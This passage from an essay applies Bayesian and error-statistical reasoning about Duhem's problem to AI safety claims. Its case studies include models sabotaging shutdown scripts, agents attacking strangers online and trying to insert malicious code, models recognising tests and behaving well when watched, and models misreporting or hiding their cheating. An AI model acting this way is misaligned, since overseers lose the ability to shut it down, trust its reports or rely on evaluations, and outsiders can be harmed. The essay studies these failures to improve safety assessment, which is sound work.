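Mayo credits John Worrall, a student of Lakatos, with similar criticisms of the Bayesian solution. Worrall, in *Philosophy of Science*, holds that experiments can give good but never conclusive grounds for rejecting a theory, and he describes two ways this can happen. Scientists may have independent reasons to think the auxiliaries more probable than the theory. Or the theory's defenders may have to adjust auxiliaries to fit the result, while a rival system explains it without such adjustments and then correctly predicts something else. He thinks the second generally happens when scientists replace one theory with another. In both cases,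 the reasons for blaming the theory come from outside the failed test.

Hartmann is more optimistic about Bayesianism as a whole, but not about this part of it. He doubts that Dorling's solution would have impressed Lakatos, who thought probability theory had contributed nothing to the writing of the history of science. Hartmann defends Bayesianism as a progressive programme in methodology that can address new questions, such as whether failing to find alternatives to a theory is evidence for it. He regards many of the foundational problems of Bayesianism as challenges for modelling, but he wants philosophers to keep exploring alternatives to it.

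### Can anything make the numbers objective?

The trouble with Dorling's figures is an example of the problem of the priors, which people usually cite as the most important objection to Bayesian epistemology (Titelbaum 2024). For a long time, the problem also seemed to justify the dominance of frequentist statistics, which doesn't use prior probabilities for hypotheses. Strevens sorts the Bayesian replies into three kinds: accepting that priors are personal, looking for rules that determine them, and relying on results that hold whatever the priors are.

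Dorling, who gives the first reply, acknowledges that his solution depends on treating probabilities as personal degrees of belief. By "rational" he means only that a person's beliefs conform to Bayes' theorem. This requirement rules out some combinations of beliefs. Worrall mentions, for example, that nobody may give a proposition a lower probability than another proposition that implies it. A developer who is 90 per cent sure that an agent keeps to its scope everywhere must therefore be at least 90 per cent sure that it does so in an isolated sandbox. But Dorling's reply still allows one person to start with S at 0.95 and another at 0.5, and it gives no reason to prefer either.

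The second reply goes back to Rudolf Carnap, who hoped that logic alone could fix the probability of a hypothesis on given evidence. To explain why this failed, Worrall uses an urn of 50 balls, each either black or white. One person treats every possible number of white balls as equally likely. Another treats each ball as equally likely to be black or white. Someone then draws a ball 10 times, returning it each time, and 6 of the draws are white. The probability that exactly half the balls are white is now about 0.05 for the first person and 0.12 for the second, and neither starting point is plainly correct.

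The prior for a claim about failure rates also depends on what is treated as equally likely. Suppose a developer claims that an agent leaves its scope in fewer than one run in 10,000. If every rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the claim has a prior of 0.0001. If each tenfold range between one in a million and 1 is equally likely, its prior is one third. A regulator could stop developers from choosing between these rules by imposing one, but it would have to justify its choice.

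Results that hold for any priors are more useful. One follows directly from Dorling's formula. If s is at least 1, a failure that S and A jointly rule out cannot raise the probability of S. A developer who claims that such a failure supports S must therefore argue that s is below 1. But this result gives only the direction of the change, and most disputes are about its size.

### Waiting for more evidence

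Many Bayesians hope that enough shared evidence will make the priors unimportant. Suppose that a developer gives S a prior probability of 0.95 and a sceptic gives it 0.5. Both know that the tests are sound, that a safe agent always passes, and that an unsafe one passes 70 per cent of the time. After 13 passes, their probabilities for S differ by less than one percentage point. If an unsafe agent passed 99 per cent of the time, they would need about 450 passes to get that close. If an unsafe agent could recognise every test and always behaved well during it, no number of passes would bring them closer.

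The developer and the critic also have to agree on the likelihoods. Suppose both give S a prior of 0.95 and a test environment a 0.8 chance of being sound, with s at 1. They differ only about r, which the developer puts at 0.1 and the critic at 1. The agent then fails repeatedly in that environment. The developer comes to blame a lasting fault in the environment, and their probability for S returns to 0.95, while the critic's stays at 0.79. More failures of the same kind cannot settle this dispute, because each person has a stable explanation for all the failures.

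In *Objectivity and Bias*, Belot investigates problems in which no method can guarantee that an inquirer will eventually reach the truth. He complains that in some of these cases Bayesian approaches leave no room for humility about the prospects of success. Even a method that would eventually reach the truth may do so too late for a developer. The developer may have to decide whether to release a model after only a handful of serious incidents, and the model's successor needs a new safety claim with less evidence behind it.

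Dorling asks only that the main result be "robust", meaning that it stays much the same when the inputs vary within our uncertainty about them. His lunar result is robust when only the auxiliary's prior varies, but less so when r is uncertain too. With r at 0.2 and a prior of 0.99 for the auxiliary, the theory's posterior is 0.30 and the auxiliary's is 0.66. Checking robustness shows when a conclusion needs more precise inputs than anyone has, though it cannot show that any set of inputs is correct.

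### A developer's own numbers

AI developers have unusual control over the inputs. They word the claim, build the test, estimate the probabilities, and earn money if the claim survives. The wording alone can raise the prior considerably, because a narrower claim should get a higher prior. Dorling remarks that whether a scientist gave Newton's theory a prior of 0.6 or 0.9 depends on how much we count as part of the theory.

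Suppose reasonable people could give S a prior between 0.5 and 0.95, A a prior between 0.6 and 0.99, r a value between 0.1 and 2, and s a value between 1 and 5. By the general formula, the posterior of S can then be anywhere from about 0.005 to 0.94. Across these ranges, the failure always counts against S, but it could divide the odds of S by anything from 1.15 to 203.

The table shows which inputs matter most by changing one input in each row and keeping the others fixed. The baseline is a prior of 0.8 for S, a prior of 0.9 for A, an r of 0.5 and an s of 2, which give S a posterior of 0.38.

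| Input changed | Range | Posterior of S at the low end | Posterior of S at the high end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior of S | 0.5 to 0.95 | 0.13 | 0.75 |
| Prior of A | 0.6 to 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.07 |
| r | 0.1 to 2 | 0.58 | 0.17 |
| s | 1 to 5 | 0.42 | 0.30 |

The two priors matter most here, followed closely by r, and the verdict can change without any of them taking an extreme value. A developer who chooses 0.9 for S, 0.8 for A, 0.25 for r and 1.5 for s ends with a probability of 0.78 for S. A critic who chooses 0.7, 0.95, 1 and 3 ends with 0.10. Both could honestly defend every figure they chose.

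With ranges this wide, the result is little more than the developer's opinion stated with false precision. To convince anyone else, the developer has to narrow the ranges or show that the decision is the same throughout them.

### Recording the numbers before the test

The easiest safeguard is to record the prior of A, the wording of S, and the values of r and s before running the test. This makes it harder to call the test unreliable afterward.

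Suppose that a faulty suite would let every agent pass. A perfect record then multiplies the odds on S by at most 1 / (1 − a), where a is the prior of A. If r and s are both 1, a failure multiplies the odds by 1 − a. A developer who records 0.6 for A instead of 0.9 therefore does better after a failure, which multiplies the odds by 0.4 instead of 0.1. But the lower prior also reduces the most that a perfect record could multiply the odds by, from 10 to 2.5, which is the same factor of four.

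If the set-up is more likely to produce false alarms than to hide misconduct, the developer should record separate figures for the two kinds of fault, with reasons.

Developers cannot list every possible failure in advance, but they can record likelihoods for broad types of conduct, such as continuing an attack after finding the name of a real company. If the agent does something that fits none of these types, the developer has to estimate the likelihoods afterwards and should say so. Recording a figure only prevents the developer from later replacing it with a more convenient one, and does not correct it if it was wrong from the start.

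### Using outsiders' numbers

Another safeguard is to take the numbers from people with no stake in the verdict. Their estimates are most useful if the developer publishes them separately. Averaging 0.78 and 0.10 gives 0.44, which matches neither opinion and hides why they differ. If two assessors agree on everything except r, they know the next experiment should estimate r. Replays like those of the Mythos 5 incident, which measured how the model acted once it had better information, can narrow such a disagreement.

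But outsiders often know too little about a system's training to estimate much. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, committed the company to working with embedded third-party evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match this. Evaluators inside a company could see failed runs and faulty environments that published reports omit. To supply independent priors, they would also need to record their estimates before discussing a result with the developer's staff, and be free to publish them. If the developer chose the evaluators and could dismiss them, their estimates might move closer to the developer's.

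In *Assessing Confidence in Frontier AI Safety Cases* (2025), Barrett and colleagues tried to put numbers on their confidence in a whole safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The safety case was for the claim that a model lacked the ability to help with cyberattacks. They found the numbers hard to assign, but thought that trying could improve the argument. They also had language models act as an expert panel that revises its estimates over several rounds. This makes the procedure easier to repeat, but similar models may share the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent experts.

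Even when experts are confident in each premise of a safety case, the probability that all the premises are true can be lower than the developer hoped. If the case needs five independent premises and each has a probability of 0.95, the probability that all five are true is only 0.77.

### Assuming the worst

Engineers who assess safety-critical software have faced the same shortage of defensible priors. Peter Bishop, Bev Littlewood, Lorenzo Strigini, Andrey Povyakalo and others developed conservative Bayesian inference to deal with it. The assessor states only the beliefs they can justify, then calculates with the least favourable prior compatible with those beliefs.

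Suppose an assessor is 95 per cent confident that an agent leaves its scope in no more than one run in 10,000, but can't say how the remaining 5 per cent is spread over higher rates. The least favourable prior then assigns probability 0.95 to a rate of exactly one in 10,000 and 0.05 to an agent that fails every time. Under this prior, the probability of a failure on the next run is about 5 per cent, nearly all of it due to the assessor's doubt.

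After 1,000 independent runs without a failure, the agent cannot be one that always fails. The least favourable prior now puts the 5 per cent on a failure rate of about one in 900, which is high enough to do harm but could still produce 1,000 clean runs. The probability of a failure on the next run is at most about 1.2 in 10,000. The assessor has therefore learned a lot from the clean runs without specifying a full prior.

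An observed failure is harder to handle in this way. The assessor's 95 per cent confidence could all be confidence that the failure rate is exactly zero, in which case one failure in a sound set-up would refute the claim completely. To get a less drastic answer, the assessor has to justify a further belief, for example that a small positive rate is more plausible than zero.

In the formula for blame, the posterior of S rises with the prior of S and falls as the prior of A, r or s rises. A cautious assessor therefore calculates the worst case from the bottom of the range for S and the top of the other three. With the wide ranges above, the result is 0.005, which would stop almost any release. If evidence had narrowed the ranges to 0.9 to 0.95 for S, 0.6 to 0.8 for A, 0.1 to 0.2 for r and 1 to 1.5 for s, the posterior would lie between 0.80 and 0.94. A developer with a release threshold of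 0.75 could then go ahead without settling the remaining disagreements, but one with a threshold of 0.9 could not.

A prior for A that is cautious for one purpose may be reckless for another. A low prior is cautious when a developer counts earlier passes as evidence, but a high one is cautious when the system fails. If the same suite produced both the passes and the failure, the assessor has to find the single value that is least favorable to the safety claim given the whole record.

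The worst case also depends on the decision. Someone deciding whether to release the system should assume that the sandbox was probably sound, so that the failure counts heavily against the system. Someone deciding whether to run another test in that sandbox should assume that it leaks. These assumptions conflict, but a developer can act on both by holding back the system and inspecting the sandbox.

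## How can a blamed auxiliary be tested separately?

A developer who suspects that a sandbox leaked can have an engineer look for the leak. The engineer's findings do not depend on anyone's opinion of the agent, so they can help settle a dispute that the priors would leave open. Mayo thinks scientists solve Duhem's problem this way, and that nobody should blame an auxiliary assumption until a test of that assumption justifies doing so. A Bayesian can use the result of the same test as further evidence.

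### Severe tests

Mayo calls a test severe if a false hypothesis would very probably have failed it. Suppose an engineer scans a sandbox for open connections and finds none. If the scan would have found 95 per cent of leaks, the claim that the sandbox was isolated has passed a fairly severe test, but if it would have found only 30 per cent, the same result is poor evidence. These percentages describe the scan, and Mayo assigns no probability to the claim.

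Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who cannot take the patient apart. Mayo accepts the comparison but points out that a doctor can test for strep throat without listing every other illness that might explain the symptoms, let alone estimating how probable each one is. An engineer can likewise look for a leak without deciding how many kinds of unsafe agent there might be. Unlike Dorling's calculation, this inspection doesn't need a figure for how well the rivals predict the failure.

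To blame a fault, an investigator has to show that it was present and that it could have produced the failure. Mayo suggests testing the suspected fault under conditions where it would very probably produce the effect. If the effect does not appear, the fault fails as an excuse, and anyone who still wants to use that excuse has to show that it is reliable. A developer who says that an open connection misled the agent could put agents they have good reason to trust in a simulated network with an open connection and see whether those agents attack strangers' machines.

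Mayo also warns against searching the data for an excuse. In her example, a researcher expects a treatment to raise the risk of lung cancer, finds no increase, and then looks for a factor that might have hidden the effect, such as extra vitamins in the treated group's diet. Such a search often turns something up whether or not the treatment is harmful. If a developer checks a log for 20 kinds of fault, and each check gives a false alarm 1 per cent of the time, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 18 per cent. The developer should confirm any fault found this way with a new test.

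### The same inspection in a Bayesian calculation

After the attack in the sandbox example, the safety claim S has a probability of 0.56, and the assumption A, that the sandbox was isolated, has a probability of 0.13. Suppose an engineer runs a scan that finds 95 per cent of leaks and reports a leak in 2 per cent of isolated sandboxes.

| Result of the scan | Probability of S | Probability of A |
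|---|---|---|
| No scan yet | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| Leak found | 0.64 | 0.003 |
| No leak found | 0.17 | 0.74 |

The scan's error rates are the likelihoods, so the result of a severe test is usually strong evidence for a Bayesian too. If the scan found only 30 per cent of leaks, a clean report would lower S only from 0.56 to 0.54. A developer who wanted to keep blaming the sandbox would have an incentive to order the weaker scan.

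Mayo and the Bayesians can disagree about rare faults. Suppose that one sandbox in 1,000 leaks and that the first scan, used as a routine check, reports a leak. The probability of a leak is only about 5 per cent, even though the scan seldom gives a false alarm, because in 1,000 sandboxes it would produce about 20 false alarms and one correct report. If engineers know how often such faults occur, they should use that figure. If nobody knows, the scan's error rates are still useful because outsiders can check them, unlike a developer's personal prior.

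### Likelihoods without priors

Sober (2004), in *Likelihood, Model Selection, and the Duhem-Quine Problem*, also complains that subjective Bayesians give nobody a reason to accept their numbers. He compares likelihoods without using priors. In his example, a patient called Newman tests positive for tuberculosis, but nobody knows which of two companies made the test kit. Each company had tried its kit on 1,000 people known to have the disease and 1,000 known not to have it. The table gives the resulting estimates of the probability of a positive test.

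| | Madison kit | Middleton kit |
|---|---|---|
| Newman has tuberculosis | 0.997 | 0.990 |
| Newman does not have it | 0.002 | 0.005 |

The positive result favours tuberculosis by about 500 to 1 if the kit came from Madison and by about 200 to 1 if it came from Middleton. It favours neither kit until we know whether Newman is ill. It very slightly favours Madison if he is, and favours Middleton by 5 to 2 if he is not. The result therefore bears differently on the hypothesis that Newman has tuberculosis and on the auxiliary assumption about where the kit came from. Sober concludes that a failed prediction need not count equally against everything that went into it.

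Dorling's likelihoods for the moon's acceleration support a similar conclusion without his priors. The observed value is evidence against the auxiliary whether or not Newton's theory was right, but it is evidence against Newton's theory only if the auxiliary was true.

However, in Sober's example, each of the four combinations gives the result a definite probability. A catchall such as "the agent is unsafe" has no definite likelihood, so the test again requires some priors. Sober's companies could also calibrate their kits on people whose condition they knew, but no developer has 1,000 agents known to be safe.

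Rowbottom (2010), in *Corroboration and auxiliary hypotheses*, defends Popper's approach to science against Duhem's problem. For Popper, a hypothesis is corroborated to the extent that it has survived serious attempts to refute it. Rowbottom argues that scientists can also measure the corroboration of auxiliaries and use it to guide their work, and that Popper's approach is therefore as good as the Bayesian one in this respect. On all these accounts, a developer should do much the same thing in practice, which is find out how hard anyone has tried to show that the test was faulty.

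### Models that resisted shutdown

It is harder to test whether an instruction was clear than whether equipment leaked, because clarity depends partly on the reader. Researchers argued over such a case in 2025, after some AI models had sabotaged attempts to shut them down. Here the safety claim S is that a model allows a shutdown when its instructions tell it to, and the auxiliary A is that the instructions were clear.

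In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) describe the experiments they ran at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation. They gave each model simple maths problems and notified it partway through that its computer would shut down. Some models altered or disabled the shutdown script to finish the problems. OpenAI's o3 did so in 79 of 100 runs. This did not yet contradict S, because nobody had told o3 to allow the shutdown.

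The researchers then added the instruction "allow yourself to be shut down". Three OpenAI models still sabotaged the script in some runs, whereas Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in every run. S and A could no longer both be true of the three OpenAI models. Several readers blamed A, because the models had also been told to finish the problems and could not obey both instructions. Claude and Gemini's compliance is some evidence that the instruction was clear enough, though those two models may have had a weaker tendency to finish the problems.

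Schlatter and colleagues tested whether unclear instructions were to blame by rewriting the prompt in four ways. In the strictest version, allowing the shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction". The clearer prompts reduced the sabotage but did not end it. OpenAI's codex-mini still prevented the shutdown in 47 per cent of runs when told to allow it even if its task was unfinished. These results shifted much of the blame from the instructions to the models, especially codex-mini.

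Researchers at Google DeepMind were preparing their own study, *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, when Palisade published these results. They ran Gemini 2.5 Pro on a similar set of maths problems, 1,000 times under each of five conditions. A run counted as compliant if the model asked for the next problem straight away, which triggered the shutdown.

| Condition | Runs in which Gemini complied at once |
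|---|---|
| No advance instruction about a shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to comply with a shutdown | 84% |
| Clearer instruction that shutdown takes priority | 100% |
| Same, with a warning that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied fully under the last three conditions, with 500 runs each. DeepMind concluded that the models had been trying to finish an ambiguous assignment and that the experiments gave little evidence of a drive to survive.

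These rates are not directly comparable with Palisade's. Palisade counted only successful sabotage, whereas DeepMind counted anything other than immediate compliance as a failure, including looking through the files or trying to submit answers early. The 16 per cent of runs in which Gemini did not comply at once after an advance instruction is therefore not a sabotage rate.

If a drive to survive had made Gemini disobey clear orders in even 1 per cent of runs, DeepMind's tests would almost certainly have exposed it in 1,000 runs. But the tests could not detect a drive that gives way to explicit orders. A reader commenting on DeepMind's post objected that a model might work out that a shutdown would stop it achieving its goals, and resist whenever nobody had forbidden it to. Developers cannot write a prohibition for every harmful action that would help with some task. One of the researchers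 replied that the wish to finish this particular task was enough to explain what they had seen. He no longer regarded the case as evidence for anything more general, though he did not claim to have ruled it out.

The two teams' results for o3 still seem to conflict, since clearer instructions ended its resistance only in DeepMind's tests. When DeepMind tried Palisade's prompts in its own environment, they worked less well than DeepMind's prompt. DeepMind's prompt also made clear that the model should keep asking for problems, because Gemini had sometimes thought that accepting a shutdown meant doing nothing. Palisade's instructions may therefore have left some doubt about what to do. But Palisade also wrote that its instruction overrode literally any other, and most operators will be less clear than that.

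Another reader thought the models were behaving as if an automatic grader would score them on the maths, as often happens in training. This reader rewrote the prompt as a scoring rule under which a model earned its points by allowing the shutdown. In 100 runs each, o3 and o4-mini never avoided the shutdown, and codex-mini did so once. The reader had used o4-mini and codex-mini, but not o3, to adjust the wording, so the o3 result is stronger evidence than the other two, for the reason Mayo gives about searching.

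Palisade published a longer study in September 2025 and answered its critics in a later update. According to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*, o3 and xAI's Grok 4 still sabotaged the shutdown under the strictest wording, Grok 4 in more than 90% of runs. Palisade thought the most likely explanation was that training had taught some models to prioritize finishing a task over following instructions. This is the task-driven rival from the earlier calculations, and it fits both DeepMind's results and Palisade's. Palisade also defended the original test by arguing that "in the real world, AI models will often face conflicting instructions", as quoted in Futurism's *Go Out Swinging*.

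Later work has narrowed the dispute but not settled it. BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited*, a one-week replication that used Palisade's measure of sabotage, concludes that apparent alignment failures can have mundane causes. It leaves open whether resistance would return under DeepMind's instructions if the stakes were higher or the shutdown looked like a system fault. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) accepts that some leading systems may resist shutdown in some situations, but argues that most of Palisade's results for twelve other models could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

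How strongly the failures count against a safety claim depends on the claim. They are weak evidence against the claim that o3 has no drive to survive, because unclear instructions and a drive to finish the task explain them well. But the claim that o3 stops when an operator tells it to in ordinary words is probably false, because the clearer prompts mostly ruled out unclear instructions as the explanation. The same goes for codex-mini and Grok 4.

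### Tests with the internet deliberately on

In its July 2026 tests, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave the agents internet access, partly so that they could download tools, so their actions online could not be blamed on a leak. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of seven models on two simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. The most serious was the attempt, mentioned earlier, to get malicious code into a real software project. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

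| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

AISI had not assumed that the agents were cut off from outsiders, so a failure of isolation cannot explain what they did. Several other assumptions remain in doubt:

- **A solvable task.** AISI had misconfigured the prompt in some runs, which led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules.
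- **Clear limits.** AISI had not specifically told the agents to leave outsiders alone on the internet or to avoid deceiving people.
- **Correct beliefs.** AISI is unsure how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. AISI's technical report, which Willison (2026) excerpts, adds that the agent in the most serious case seems to have mistaken the project for part of the exercise.

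The runs provide a partial test of the first assumption. AISI reports that agents sometimes misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended, so the misconfigured prompt cannot be the whole explanation. Estimating how much it contributed would require the number of runs and failures both with and without the error.

Järviniemi and colleagues' replays of the incident test the other two auxiliaries. Explicitly prohibiting the attacks stopped most of them, whereas correcting Mythos 5's beliefs did not. The missing prohibition is therefore the strongest candidate for a share of the blame. But AISI had left it out because it wasn't clear that models trained to behave well needed one. If the safety claim was that Mythos 5 would leave strangers alone without being told to, the missing prohibition doesn't reduce the blame on that claim.

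Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, found the attacks "entirely unsurprising", given open internet access and disabled safety filters. These conditions made the attacks possible but do not explain why an agent would choose to deceive a stranger. The other five models took no such actions in 44 runs, although some may have lacked the ability.

The difference between Mythos 5 (21 per cent of runs) and GPT-5.6 Sol (3 per cent) also needs caution. Most of the actions came from one long run by a single agent, which left messages and accounts online for others to use. Later agents found them, so the nine runs were not independent.

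### How much are clean reruns worth?

After finding and repairing a fault, a developer can run the same agent again. Suppose that a safe agent never fails in a sound set-up, and that an unsafe one fails in a proportion f of runs. If n independent reruns are all clean, then

o′(S) = o(S) / (1 − f)ⁿ

The table applies this to the sandbox example, in which the attack had lowered S to 0.56.

| Failure rate of an unsafe agent | Odds on S multiplied by, after 50 clean reruns | Probability of S afterwards | Clean reruns needed to reach 0.9 |
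|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 65 | 0.99 | 24 |
| 5% | 13 | 0.94 | 38 |
| 1% | 1.7 | 0.68 | 194 |
| 0.1% | 1.05 | 0.57 | 1,945 |

An unsafe agent that fails 8 per cent of the time would have less than a 2 per cent chance of getting through 50 reruns without a failure. An agent that fails 1 per cent of the time would have a 60 per cent chance, so in Mayo's terms the 50 reruns are a severe test for an agent with the higher failure rate but a poor one at the lower rate.

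The value of the reruns also depends on whether any result could change a decision. Suppose the developer will release the agent only if S has a probability of at least 0.9. If unsafe agents fail in 1 per cent of runs, 50 clean reruns raise S only to 0.68, so the developer still would not release the agent. A failure would refute S, but the developer is already holding the agent back. Fifty reruns alone therefore cannot change the release decision. If unsafe agents fail in 8 per cent of runs, 50 clean reruns would make S nearly certain, and the developer could release the agent.

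Nobody knows f exactly, and using the average of its possible values overstates the evidence from clean reruns. Suppose an unsafe agent is equally likely to fail in 8 per cent of runs or in 1 per cent. With the average rate of 4.5 per cent, 50 clean reruns would multiply the odds on S by 10. The correct factor is 3.2, because an agent with the higher rate would probably have failed during the reruns, but one with the lower rate probably would not. As clean runs accumulate, nearly all the remaining probability that the agent is unsafe comes from the lower rate.

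The developer can roughly estimate f from models that have already failed, such as those that attacked outsiders in Järviniemi and colleagues' simulated challenges. But f is specific to the scenario, so fifty repeats of one exercise provide little evidence about how the agent would behave in a different one.

### When clean reruns mislead

The calculation assumes that an unsafe agent behaves in a rerun as it would elsewhere, but the agent may recognise the test. In DeepMind's experiments, when Gemini did not comply at once, it wondered in 33 per cent of cases whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. The figure was 89 per cent when it had been told in advance to comply. Such a model might misbehave because it thinks the obstacle is a puzzle, or behave well because it thinks someone is watching.

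Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that an unsafe agent would recognise the test and behave perfectly in every run. A perfect record can then multiply the odds on S by at most 10, as with a test suite that may be faulty. If f is 8 per cent for the other unsafe agents, the first 50 clean reruns already give a factor of about 8.8, so further reruns add little. The developer would do better to spend the money on making the test harder to recognise. OpenAI added a similar warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication. It states that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings, and that readers should consider the results together with the findings on whether the model notices tests.

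An inspection of the equipment avoids this difficulty, because an engineer can look for an open connection without running the agent at all.

Retraining causes a different problem, because after a serious failure a developer will probably change the model as well as the test. If the new model then passes, the result supports a safety claim about that model but is not evidence about the old one. To find out whether the old model or a fault in the test caused the failure, the developer has to keep a copy of the old model and test it.

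A new model can also be better in one respect and worse in another. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. But AISI (2026) found in simulations that Astra carried out unsanctioned software supply-chain attacks more often than previous OpenAI models did. Both findings can be correct, because the first covers violations overall and the second covers one kind of attack. A developer who replaced Sol with Astra could not use OpenAI's overall result to answer doubts about supply-chain attacks.

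The retest is weaker still if the developer trained the new model on scenarios like the one in the original failure. The model may have learned to handle those scenarios without becoming safer in others, so it matters whether the developer built a test before or after training. OpenAI updated the system card to identify which alignment tests it had built after training.

Asking a model why it failed, instead of doing the reruns, can mislead developers. Schlatter and colleagues found that models often explained that they had ignored the user's instruction to allow a shutdown because a higher-level instruction from the developer took priority. The researchers then moved the shutdown instruction to the developer's level. If the explanation had been right, sabotage should have fallen, but it increased.

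AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports similar trouble with models that broke the rules of hacking exercises. When AISI asked about it afterwards, the models did not reliably admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating, though in some runs a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. A model's claim that the instructions confused it is therefore a hypothesis, which the developer can test by clarifying the instructions, running the same model again and counting the failures.
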